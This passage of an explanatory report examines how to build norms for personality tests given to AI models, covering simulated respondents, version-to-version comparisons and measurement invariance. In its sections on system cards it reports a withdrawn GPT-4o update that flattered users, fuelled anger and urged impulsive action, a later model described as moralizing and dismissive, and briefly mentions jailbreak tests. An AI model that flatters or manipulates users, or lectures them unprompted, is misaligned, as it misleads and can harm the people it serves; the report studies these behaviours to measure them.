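
where n is the average number of respondents per cluster and ρ is how similar respondents in the same cluster are, from 0 to 1. Plisiecki and colleagues put ρ at roughly .09 to .13 for models from the same organisation. With 101 models from 11 organisations, n is about 9.2 and the design effect is between 1.7 and 2.1. For estimating an average, the 101 models are therefore worth about 50 to 60 unrelated ones. The true number is probably lower still, because some organisations contributed three or four models and others 18.

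Keeping one model per developer would be the simplest remedy, but the norms would then depend heavily on which model the tester kept, because models from the same developer can score very differently. GPT-5.4 scores .31 on A and .79 on B, while GPT-5.4-Pro scores .09 and .48. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are close on B but score .53 and .09 on A, a gap that spans almost the whole range of the served models.

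The same differences are a problem for Krishna and colleagues, who saved money by testing smaller or older relatives of some flagship models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.5. They argue that models in the same family have consistent capabilities and error rates. That may be true, but it doesn't establish that the models have similar personalities, and the Gemini scores show that relatives can describe themselves in very different ways.

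A better solution is to keep all the models from each developer and give each developer the same total weight. Each of the 18 PLLuM models would then get one eighteenth of its developer's weight, and each of the four scored Mistral models would get a quarter. This would keep developers with many models from dominating the norms while preserving the differences among their models.

A developer's name is an imperfect guide to which models are related. Seven of the 18 PLLuM models, for example, are built on Meta's Llama, so they are related to another company's models. A method called PhyloLM estimates such relationships from what models write. It treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)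 compares PhyloLM with its own measure of similarity on 30 models and finds that the two rank pairs of models differently. There is no agreed family tree yet, so grouping by developer remains the practical choice, with known exceptions such as the Llama-based models regrouped by hand.

### Small and retired models

Half of the open-weight models have fewer than about 12 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and some have fewer than one billion. Models that small can run on a phone, and they belong in the norms for anyone choosing a model for that purpose. But they distort the comparison for a company choosing among the most capable assistants, because size is related to the scores. Among post-trained models of the same family and generation, A falls by about .09 for every tenfold increase in parameters.

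This could explain much of Opus 4.7's unusual A score. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but if this one has a trillion parameters, it is about 80 times the size of the typical model in the sample. The trend would then predict a score of about .31, which is .17 below the median of .48. The actual score of .25 is only a little lower than that. The prediction is rough because models of similar size vary a great deal, but it shows how a score could be unusual among all models without being unusual among large ones.

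Makers of children's tests face the same issue with age. Many use continuous norming, which fits a curve across all ages instead of building separate norms for each one. EFPA notes that eight age groups of 70 children can then be as informative as eight groups of 200 with separate norms. A tester could fit a curve across model sizes in the same way, but could not use it for models whose size is secret. EFPA also rates any extension of the curve beyond the range tested as inadequate.

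Small models also add noise. The inventory repeats two items to check whether a model answers consistently. Among the open-weight models, the repeated answers correlated at only .25 and .49, compared with .82 and .75 when the served models took the original wording. Plisiecki and colleagues expected this inconsistency from small models.

Retired models don't belong in norms for buyers, who can't choose them, although a historian of chatbots would want them included. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 became unavailable between the earlier study and July 2026, and nobody outside their developers can give them the new test. Llama 3 70B was also no longer available on the service the researchers used, but Meta had published its weights, so the researchers ran it themselves and included it in the open-weight sample. Open-weight norms represent the commercial market less well, but other researchers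 can reproduce them years later.

### When to renew the norms

The *Standards* make the publisher responsible for renewing norms often enough to keep interpretations accurate, but set no deadline. EFPA allows ten to twenty years for human norms, which is too long for AI models. Nine of 50 models disappeared in eight months, and at that rate half of a norm group would be gone in a little over two years.

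The population of models can change quickly, because new models may not resemble the ones they replace. When Krishna and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the later GPT-5.1, "patient" rose from 79th to 17th of 144 traits and "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. Norms based on models from GPT-4o's time would make a typical newer assistant look unusually dry.

One option is to add every new model to the norms as soon as someone tests it, which EFPA calls dynamic updating. This keeps the norms current, but a model's percentile can change even though its answers haven't. A model at the median in January might be at the 30th percentile by December because the models added since then score higher. The updated percentile is useful to a buyer in December, but the change confuses anyone who compares reports from different months. Dated editions, perhaps two a year, avoid this confusion as long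 as the old tables remain available and every percentile comes with the date of its norms.

Each new edition should also retest a few of the same open-weight models, run on the tester's own machines. Their weights don't change, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the wording, the settings or the software. The tester should find that cause before concluding that models in general have changed.

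## The case for simulated respondents

Norms from people or other models exist only for items that enough of them have already answered, so a tester who writes a new item has to find another norm group. The tester can avoid this by using simulated respondents, because a model can answer the item as each of a thousand people described to it in an afternoon.

The tester needs personas, which are short descriptions of people. The tester can take them from an existing collection, write them from the age, job and education of real survey participants, or ask a model to invent them. The tester then puts one persona in the prompt, adds an item and its answer scale, and records the model's answer. This is repeated until there is a completed questionnaire for every persona. The mean and SD of this simulated population's scores serve as the norms.

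*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) used an early version of simulated respondents to check whether personality tests work on models. It combined 50 self-descriptions from a dialogue dataset with different wordings of the instructions, which gave 1,250 response profiles per model. As a norm group, though, these profiles would represent only 50 simulated people who each took the test 25 times.

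Simulating respondents is very cheap. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) put the cost at about $90 to $160 for 37 models to each answer 68 items as 100 people, or at most a few cents per questionnaire. Simulated respondents can also take the test with exactly the same wording, format and settings as the model being scored, which human norm groups almost never do. They can answer items that no human sample has seen. They also show the range of answers a model can produce, whereas its usual score is a single point in that range.

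The method suits some new items better than others. For example, Contreras's questions about chatbot habits, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, make little sense for an imagined animal-shelter worker, who has no such habits.

### MindShift and its distressed norm group

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical test with 567 true-or-false statements. They scored 15 scales, such as anxiety, depression and cynicism, plus three that check whether the answers are believable.

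Each simulated respondent combines one of 100 personas from a dialogue dataset with one of 45 descriptions written for the study, which gives 4,500 respondents per model. Each of the 15 scales has three descriptions, one meant to lower the score, one meant to raise it slightly and one meant to raise it a lot. For depression, the first describes an optimist who laughs a lot and the last describes someone with severe depression and suicidal thoughts.

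Human norms exist for this test, but Vasiliuk and colleagues didn't use them because they judged the average scores of people and models too different. Instead, they calculated T-scores from the answers of 41 models, with and without the added descriptions. At 4,500 answers per model, 41 models would give 184,500 answers, but they report 135,000, which would fit 30 models, so the exact make-up of the norm group is uncertain.

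A T-score of 50 here is the average score of a very unusual group of respondents. If every model contributed all its respondents, only 1 in 46 would be a persona with nothing added, and 30 in 46 would have a description meant to raise one of the 15 scales.

Mixing plain and distressed personas in one pool changes the scores. Suppose plain personas agree with 20 percent of the depression items on average, distressed personas agree with 60 percent, and each group has an SD of 15 percentage points. A pool with equal numbers of both has a mean of 40 percent and an SD of 25 points, because the gap between the groups adds to the spread. A respondent who agrees with 40 percent of the items gets a T-score of 50 in this pool and looks average. Scored against plain personas alone, the same respondent would get 63. The average plain persona gets 42 in the mixed pool and looks less depressed than average.

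The published scores fit this pattern. When models answered as plain personas, 20 of the 25 listed had a depression T-score below 50, and the median was 45. The most likely explanation is that the models were playing fairly ordinary people, while the norm group included many unhappy ones. This matters less for the main purpose of *MindShift*, which was to measure how much adding each description changes a model's scores.

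### The typical person and the self/human gap

The only persona Plisiecki and colleagues used was a typical, average human. The self/human gap is how much more a model agrees with items about distress and flaws when it answers as that human than when it answers as itself.

In data from an earlier study of 50 models, the 12 models with the lowest scores on scale A agreed with distress items at only .07 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when answering as themselves, but at .41 when answering as a typical person. The 12 highest-scoring models hardly changed, from .54 to .55. Models can therefore score low on A even though they are able to agree with distress items.

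The gap has provisional norms too. Among the open-weight post-trained models, the median is .04 and the 90th percentile is .17. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has a gap of .37, while its base version has a gap of −.02. Post-training probably caused most of that difference, although the two versions also answered in different formats.

Using the .41 as a human norm is risky because it is only what 12 models produced when asked for an average person, and Plisiecki and colleagues did not check it against human answers. It also has no usable SD. When 41 models answered as a typical human, the spread between models fell to 40 percent of its usual size. This shows that the models largely agree about one imagined person, but a z-score requires a measure of how much people differ from one another. The agreement also doesn't prove that the models are right, because models trained on similar text may share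 the same stereotype.

### Means and spread

A simulated population can stand in for a human norm group only if it has roughly the right means, spread and correlations between items. Correlations matter because a trait score combines many items.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents and found that 35 compared only average answers. They then compared simulated and real answers in four public datasets.

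Across 133 items from one of the datasets, the mean simulated and human answers correlated at .77, so the model predicted fairly well which statements people tend to agree with. But a constant error, such as every simulated mean being half a point too high, would make every percentile calculated from those means wrong without changing the correlation.

A tester can use some real answers to correct the simulated means. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, did this item by item, using part of a human sample, and almost eliminated the differences in average trait scores. However, a quarter of a 2,000-person sample is 500 people, who could serve as a norm group without any simulation.

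A bigger problem is that simulated answers to an item usually vary less than human answers do, which an accurate mean can hide. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea, whose unpublished data the models were unlikely to have seen. Some models matched the human averages well, but their distributions were further from the human ones than the distribution from a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions.

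Dividing by an SD that is too small makes every z-score too large:

z against simulated respondents = z against people / (simulated SD / human SD)

The table applies the median ratios from Ahn and colleagues to the hypothetical model introduced earlier, which scored 4.2 on agreeableness, compared with a human adult average of 3.7 and an SD of 0.6. It assumes that the simulated mean is correct and that the spread of trait scores narrows as much as the spread of single-item scores.

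| Source of the ratio | Simulated SD / human SD | z | T | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 1.00 | 0.8 | 58 | 80th |
| Megastudy (18 studies with one participant pool) | 0.63 | 1.3 | 63 | 91st |
| Twin-2K-500 (survey of 2,058 people) | 0.58 | 1.4 | 64 | 92nd |
| SocSci210 (social science experiments) | 0.49 | 1.7 | 67 | 96th |
| ANES (US election survey, 2016) | 0.99 | 0.8 | 58 | 80th |

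The election survey shows that simulated answers don't always vary too little, though Ahn and colleagues' main analysis of it used only four items. At the other extreme, with a simulated SD about half the human one, roughly a third of real people would score more than two simulated SDs from the mean, compared with about 5 percent if the SD were correct.

Part of the missing variety is at the ends of the scale, where norms matter most. When Di Cursi and colleagues had GPT-4 answer one item at a time as particular Facebook users, its openness scores were off by about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 points for the least open quarter. Their simulations of people with very high or very low trait scores generally came out closer to the average than the people themselves.

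### Individuals don't have to be right

Simulations of particular people, often called digital twins, do much worse than the averages suggest. In the four datasets, the simulated answers explained only 2 to 11 percent of the variation in how individuals differed from the average answer. In the Megastudy, no other model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, beat GPT-4.1.

This is less damaging for norms than it sounds. As Ahn and colleagues point out, shuffling the simulated answers to an item among the participants would not change their mean or spread. Building a norm table requires knowing how many people would choose "strongly agree", not which ones.

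Fine-tuning, or training a model further on a particular kind of data, can help with one of the two goals while hurting the other. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on participants' earlier survey answers produced 93 percent of the human spread in the Megastudy, up from 63 percent, but it became worse at predicting what made each participant different. That is a good trade-off for someone building norms. The result is also encouraging for new items, because the training data came from an earlier survey. But the averages got no closer to the human ones, so the norms could still be off-centre.

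### Respondents who are too consistent

A trait's spread depends on its items' correlations as well as on the spread of each item. For k items with equal SDs and an average correlation of r:

trait SD = item SD × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

Simulated respondents often answer too consistently, which raises the correlations between items. Suppose the simulated SD of each item is 60 percent of the human one, but the items correlate at .70 when they should correlate at .35. On a ten-item trait, the SD of the trait scores would be 80 percent of the human one. The effects of the low item SDs and the high correlations partly cancel, but they may not do so to the same extent for every trait.

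In *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), the spread of simulated scores clearly didn't match the human spread. The study gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires, had each model invent a person to match each questionnaire, and then gave the invented people the 44-item Big Five Inventory. In a large internet sample that took the same inventory, standard deviations (SDs) were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The invented populations had SDs of 0.88 to 1.51 on extraversion and only 0.23 to 0.36 on agreeableness. With GPT-4o's population as the norm group, a score 0.7 points above the mean has a z-score of 0.5 on extraversion and 3.0 on agreeableness.

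The extraversion result probably comes from the 826 questionnaires, which GPT-4o had filled in for an earlier study. Their extraversion scores ran from 0 to 6, with an SD of 2.79. The largest SD possible with their mean is 2.91, so nearly all the scores must have been close to 0 or 6, making the population almost entirely extreme introverts and extreme extraverts.

Correlations between traits were also odd. Among the people invented by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, extraversion on the first questionnaire correlated at .86 with agreeableness on the second, although the two are supposed to be separate traits. Compared with this population, a kind but quiet respondent would look very rare.

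Excessive consistency also makes a test look more reliable than it is. A reliability of .99, which GPT-4o's invented people reached on extraversion, implies a standard error of measurement of one T-score point. With the reliability of .84 used earlier, the error is four points. A tester who takes the reliability from simulated respondents will report margins of error that are too narrow.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested how well 37 models reproduced the whole pattern of people's answers. They had answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items on change at work, engagement and performance. They asked the models to answer as 100 of these employees, giving them details such as age, education and job. They then combined comparisons of the distributions, correlations and other statistics into an overall similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match.

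| Source of the answers | Similarity to all 263 employees |
|---|---|
| Best of the 37 models | .81 |
| Statistical formula fitted to the other 163 employees | .82 |
| The 100 employees' own answers | .89 |

The formula, a Gaussian copula, generates artificial respondents with the same answer frequencies and correlations as real ones, without a language model. It could draw on 163 people's answers to these very items, none of which the models saw. That is a large advantage, so coming within .01 of it is respectable. But .81 was the best of 37 results, and a tester without human data would not know which model to pick.

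For the typical model, a simple classifier could still separate the simulated answers from human answers almost perfectly. The simulated answers usually showed the right relationships between attitudes, engagement and performance, but they also showed indirect effects that were absent from the employees' data.

Newer work hasn't solved the problem. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites studies in which errors in the correlations remained after researchers gave the personas long backstories or fine-tuned the models. It also cites evidence that models describe a group's answers better than they simulate its members. Asking a model what percentage of adults would choose each answer might therefore give better norms for single items, but calculating the trait SD would still require an estimate of how the items correlate.

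### Who gets simulated

Personas that a model invents don't represent the human population well. In the populations Amidei and colleagues studied, average ages were between 28 and 32, and most people lived in large American cities. GPT-4o's personas were 99 percent white, GPT-3.5's personas were 91 percent female, and every person Llama 3.2 3B invented was a white heterosexual man. A tester can avoid this by taking the personas' ages, jobs and locations from a census, though the model still has to answer the test.

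The choice of simulating model matters just as much. The next table compares a raw conscientiousness score of 4.4 with each of the five populations, all of which came from the same 826 questionnaires.

| Model that simulated the norm group | Mean | SD | T for a raw score of 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.73 | 0.27 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.75 | 0.30 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.70 | 0.32 | 41 |
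| GPT-3.5 | 4.04 | 0.21 | 67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.96 | 0.25 | 68 |

The same score is clearly low in three populations and clearly high in the other two. If each model under test supplied its own norm group, the models' T-scores couldn't be compared.

### Human norms or a model's own range

Simulated respondents should replace human norms only as a last resort. They are reasonable for trying out a new item before paying for a human sample, or for a rough first guess at the item's mean. Researchers need at least a small human sample to check the mean and SD before they call a model unusual by human standards.

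Simulated respondents are much better for mapping what a single model can do than for standing in for real people, because mapping doesn't require them to resemble real people. Suppose two models both score 4.6 on conscientiousness when answering as themselves. When they answer as 100 different characters, the first model's scores run from 4.3 to 4.8 and the second's from 1.5 to 4.9. The first model gives much the same answers whichever character it plays. The second can describe a very careless person, so its original score of 4.6 is more informative about how it presents itself.

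Real models differ in this way. Amidei and colleagues also altered the 826 questionnaires to give every persona the maximum neuroticism score of 6. When the resulting characters took the test again, those played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.00 and those played by Llama 3.2 3B averaged 3.94. In *MindShift*, scores moved in the intended order in 91 percent of comparisons for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, but in only 55 percent for the instruction-tuned Falcon 7B.

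A model's place in its own range still depends on which personas the tester includes. For each scale, *MindShift* has twice as many persona descriptions meant to raise the score as to lower it, so a model's usual answers will tend to fall in the lower half of that range. Testers who want to compare models should give them all the same list of personas and publish it with the scores.

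## The case for comparing a model with its own earlier versions

People who already use a model often care less about how it ranks than about what an update will change. A company that runs its help desk on a chatbot, for example, will want to know whether a new version is blunter with customers or quicker to give in to them. The right baseline for this comparison is the old version's score, which the company can get without testing a sample of people, rival products or personas.

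The comparison also cancels errors that both versions share. Suppose a model's answers overstate its agreeableness by 0.4 points because its training taught it to describe itself favourably. If the model is scored against human norms, all 0.4 points count as agreeableness. If the next version overstates its agreeableness by the same amount, the difference between the two versions is still correct. The difference is wrong only if the update changed how favourably the model describes itself.

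Developers also know what they changed between versions, so if a score moves after a single training run, that run is the likely cause. A gap between a model and the human average doesn't help them find a cause in this way.

### Before and after post-training

Plisiecki and colleagues compared base and post-trained models in 67 matched pairs. Both models in a pair have the same size and the same original training. They excluded 11 more pairs because the post-trained models gave too few valid answers. Scores on B, the scale for warmth and other pleasant claims, rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average, and the average change was positive at all 11 organisations. Scores on A, the scale for distress and flaws, rose by only .04 on average, but individual pairs moved by as much as +.41 and −.39, so post-training may have changed some models a great deal despite the small average change.

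Part of the rise in B could come from the restricted answer format that the base models needed, rather than from training. The format is an even bigger problem for claims about when the change happens. Plisiecki and colleagues found that the large movements on A among OLMo's intermediate versions come at supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers. But the test format changes at that stage too. OLMo 2 13B went from .24 to .48 on A and from .14 to .72 on B at that stage. Over the next two stages, which used the same format, it stayed at about .48 on A and fell to .65 on B. Testing the finished assistants in the base models' format as well would show how much of the jump comes from the format.

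An increased tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content may also have contributed. When an assistant agreed with contradictory statements more than its base model did, its scores on both scales also tended to be higher than the base model's (r = .56 for A and .51 for B).

### Is the change bigger than the noise?

Measurement error alone can make two versions score differently. Clinical psychologists have the same problem when they test a patient before and after treatment, and many of them use the reliable change index:

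index = (new − old) / (SEM × √2)

The √2 is there because both scores contain measurement error. If nothing has changed, the index falls between −1.96 and +1.96 about 95 percent of the time, so values outside that range count as reliable changes.

For scale A, the published percentiles give a rough SD. The 10th and 90th percentiles of a normal curve are 2.56 SDs apart, and among post-trained models they are .34 and .59, so the SD is .25 / 2.56, or about .10. Plisiecki and colleagues put the reliability of A at .84, which gives:

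SEM = .10 × √(1 − .84) = .04

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × .04 × √2 = .11

Of the 67 pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell the most, from .47 as a base model to .08 as an assistant. Its index is −.39 / .057, or about −7, which is far too large to be noise.

That calculation is a little generous, because base models answer less consistently. With their own SD (.12) and reliability (.62), their SEM is about .075. The errors of the two versions then combine to √(.075² + .04²) = .085, and the smallest reliable change between a base model and its assistant rises to about .16. The fall in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B still passes easily. Other models of the same generation moved quite differently:

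| Model | A as a base model | A as an assistant | Change | Larger than .16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | .18 | .52 | +.34 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-2B | .32 | .49 | +.17 | Barely |
| Qwen3.5-9B | .31 | .34 | +.03 | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | .47 | .08 | −.39 | Yes |

All four models switched from the restricted format to a chat format. If the switch had shifted scores by a fixed amount, all four would have moved together, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the largest model's fall. It could still have contributed, because the chat format let that model refuse items and it refused unusually often.

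Plisiecki and colleagues contrast this fall with the previous generation's 30-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from .35 to .42. That rise is well within the noise.

With 67 pairs, about three would pass the threshold by chance even if post-training had no effect on A. A tester who searches a long list for the biggest change should therefore retest the model that shows it.

The index can also miss changes that matter. A fall of .11 would take an assistant from the median of the post-trained norms to about the 16th percentile, and any smaller change would count as noise. With models, unlike patients, a tester can get round this by giving each version the same questionnaire twenty times in an afternoon. Suppose the old version averages 3.90 on agreeableness over twenty runs, the new one averages 4.05, and single runs of either have an SD of 0.15. The standard error of the difference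 is 0.15 × √(2/20), or 0.047, so the rise of 0.15 is more than three standard errors. But the rise is only a quarter of the SD among the human adults in the earlier example, so few users may notice it.

### Eight months without an update

Comparing a model with its earlier versions only works if scores stay stable when the model hasn't changed. Plisiecki and colleagues checked this by giving 41 served models the same items about eight months after the earlier study. On both scales, the old and new scores correlated at .93. Single items correlated at .56, about the same as items that happened to be repeated within the earlier study (.53), so the eight months added hardly any noise. Shao and colleagues also found that repeated runs of one model differed far less than runs of different models.

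A correlation does not reflect a change that is the same for every model. If every model's score had risen by .20 over the eight months, the correlation would still be .93.

The 41 models include some successive versions from the same developer. Comparing these versions avoids the format problem because all the models answered in the same way. The SD among the models is about .13 on A and .09 on B. With a reliability of .93, the smallest reliable change is about .10 on A and .07 on B.

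| Earlier and later version | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2-0905 and K2.6 | .40 → .13 | .77 → .55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | .34 → .33 | .67 → .76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash (preview) | .53 → .31 | .82 → .75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro (preview) | .09 → .09 | .86 → .75 |

Kimi's scores fell on both scales by much more than noise would explain. Claude Sonnet's score stayed the same on A and rose on B. Google's Flash model fell clearly on A, but its fall on B is borderline. The Pro model started so close to zero on A that it had little room to fall, so only its fall on B is informative.

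### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Developers compare versions before every release, but in April 2025 OpenAI did so and still released a model that it had to withdraw. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April and made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the process took about a day.

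Before release, the new version's scores on fixed sets of test conversations were fine, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had the right baseline but hadn't measured the trait that changed. User approval was a poor substitute for measuring it, because a model that flatters people may well please them in a short trial. OpenAI suspects that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the problem. One of them was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The finished version therefore needs its own comparison with the earlier model, even when each change has been tested separately.

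### Sycophancy and character in system cards

OpenAI added a sycophancy measure to its next major release, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, compares two GPT-5 models with the latest GPT-4o on conversations resembling real use. GPT-4o scored .145, gpt-5-main .052 and gpt-5-thinking .040, where lower means less sycophantic. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users.

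The results from real users are stronger evidence than the test scores, because OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a low score on a similar test is partly what that training aimed at. The reduction in real conversations suggests that the improvement went beyond the test. The card names OpenAI o3 as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking but gives no sycophancy score for it, so the figures show that gpt-5-thinking is less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but not whether it improved on o3. Finding out whether gpt-5-thinking or GPT-4o flatters more than a person would require a human baseline.

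Anthropic measures more character traits. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. An investigator model ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with each version, in scenarios ranging from routine requests to attempts at misuse. A judge model then scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including warmth and sycophancy (unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition).

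Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models. It was also less warm and less funny than Mythos 5, and more of a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. The model may flatter less partly because it is less friendly in general. A buyer who saw only the sycophancy result would see the update simply as an improvement.

Whether a model has improved also depends on which earlier model it is compared with. On traits such as supporting users' autonomy, Mythos 5.1 often did better than Mythos 5 but worse than Claude Opus 5. Customers moving from Opus 5 should therefore expect a different change than those moving from Mythos 5.

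Version names can obscure the choice of baseline. In August 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the July version in its coding product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares the August version with the model it replaced in ChatGPT, the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant. ChatGPT users need that comparison, but a researcher studying how GPT-5.6 Sol changed between July and August would need the July version as the baseline.

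The August tests used simulated users in long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The new version mostly performed about as well as the old one but did significantly worse on self-harm. Tests with real users showed no increase in bad replies, but conversations about self-harm make up a small share of traffic, so a short trial could miss a moderate rise. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy.

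### When the test changes too

A difference between two versions' scores is only meaningful if the test stayed the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards. OpenAI therefore reports new results for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, next to those for Astra. Less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI updated some of the alignment tests and added Astra's results on the updated tests. A reader who took the old model's score from one edition of the card and the new model's from another could mistake a change in the test for a change in behaviour.

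Model judges cause a similar problem. Anthropic used Mythos 5 as the judge, even though it was also one of the models being compared. If a judge gives higher scores to replies that resemble its own, that bias could account for part of Mythos 5's lead in warmth. A second judge from another developer could score the same transcripts to test this. Anthropic also notes that the scores depend on its choice of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models, which is another reason to compare scores only within one card.

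Some tests favour the new version because they were built around cases that earlier versions handled badly, as OpenAI's more difficult safety tests were. Suppose two versions each mishandle 10 prompts out of 100, but only 5 of those prompts are the same. If the test consists of the 10 prompts that the old version got wrong, the old version fails all of them and the new one fails 5. The new version appears to fail half as often, even though the two are equally good. OpenAI said it expected older models to score low on its tests of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) because the prompts targeted those models. A second set of prompts, chosen without looking at either version's answers, would give a fairer comparison.

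### Retired versions and slow drift

Fair comparisons require access to the old version, and developers often withdraw it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in general use for only a few days, so outside researchers had little time to test it. The model behind a name may also change while the name stays in use. GPT-4o, for example, had five major updates in its first year. In its system cards, OpenAI generally uses the latest version of each older model for comparison, and that version may not behave as the model did at launch.

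Auditors can prepare for this by saving full transcripts as well as scores. If the judge changes later, the new judge can rescore the old version's replies. But transcripts don't help if the auditor later wants to ask the old version new questions.

Slow drift is harder to notice. Suppose a model scores .30 on A and each update adds .08. A reliable change requires a difference of at least .11, so no comparison with the previous version shows one. After five updates, however, the model scores .70 and has moved from the lowest tenth of post-trained models to the highest.

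Also comparing each new version with a fixed early one would reveal this after the second update, when the total change reaches .16. The tester has to choose that early version in advance and keep it available. Developers can do this easily, but other testers often can't.

Outsiders can't work out the total change across several versions from published system cards either. Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. If the next two cards report further reductions, each with a new judge and new scenarios, readers will know that sycophancy fell each time but not how much it has fallen since Sonnet 4.6.

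## Whether a score means the same in people and in models

Errors that cancel when two versions of one model are compared may not cancel when a model is compared with a person. A chatbot that scores higher on agreeableness than 80 percent of adults is more agreeable than they are only if the questionnaire works the same way for chatbots and people. Critics say that it doesn't, and that the percentile is therefore not a valid comparison. Others reply that models' scores are consistent, that they predict what models write, or that they are useful descriptions even if they measure no trait.

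### Structure, loadings and intercepts

Psychologists often describe the answer to a questionnaire item with a simple equation:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

In the examples below, the trait is a respondent's distance from the human average, in SDs. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one SD. The intercept is the expected answer from a respondent at that average, and the error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word. Under full measurement invariance, two respondents with the same trait level have the same chance of giving each answer, even if they belong to different groups. Researchers usually test for it in steps.

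The first requirement is equal structure, meaning that the same items belong to the same traits in people and models. The item "I leave my belongings around" counts against conscientiousness in people. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Aren't Human* that it does not apply to a language model, which has no belongings. If models' answers to this item are unrelated to their answers to the other conscientiousness items, the structure differs.

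The next step requires equal loadings. Suppose every item has an intercept of 3.7 in both groups, but a loading of 0.6 in people and 0.3 in models. A model whose trait is two SDs above the human average scores 3.7 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.3. Against human norms with an SD of 0.6, that is one SD above the mean, or the 84th percentile, although the model's trait level is at about the 98th.

Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts. Take a test with two items, "I am kind" and "I take time out for others", which both have a loading of 0.6 in people and in chatbots. A chatbot has nothing else to do with its time, so it may agree with the second item more readily than an equally agreeable person would. Ignoring error, the answers could look like this:

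| Respondent | "I am kind" | "I take time out for others" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of average agreeableness | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Chatbot with the same agreeableness | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The chatbot's score of 4.2 puts it at the 80th percentile of adults, although it is exactly as agreeable as the average person. The whole gap comes from one intercept. If every chatbot has that same intercept, they all score half a point too high, but comparisons among chatbots are still correct.

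To test for invariance, researchers fit the equation to both groups, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal, and check how much the fit worsens. One common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which has a maximum of 1 and counts as good at .95 or more. By a common rule of thumb, a drop of more than .01 at any step is a failure. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applies these steps to simulated men and women. The CFI was .954 with equal structure, .953 with equal loadings and .932 with equal intercepts. The items worked similarly for both sexes, but the last drop was too large, so a difference between their average scores could have come from the intercepts.

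### The 2023 validity study

The dispute over models developed from *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), in which Sühr, Samadi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They first gave the models the 50-item Big Five questionnaire from the OpenPsychometrics file and compared the answers with those of about a million people.

They tested for agree bias, in which a respondent agrees with opposite statements. To measure it, they flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items and subtracted their average from the average for the other items. A respondent who answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" scores 4 − 2 = 2, because the second answer flips from 4 to 2. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89 percent of people, but this was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, which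 was significant (p < .005).

Agree bias changes the intercepts. With a bias of 1.5, answers to ordinary items are about 0.75 too high, and answers to reverse-keyed items are about 0.75 too low after flipping. On a trait with five items of each kind, the errors cancel. On a trait with seven ordinary items and three reverse-keyed ones, the score is 0.3 points too high, which is half an SD if the human SD is 0.6.

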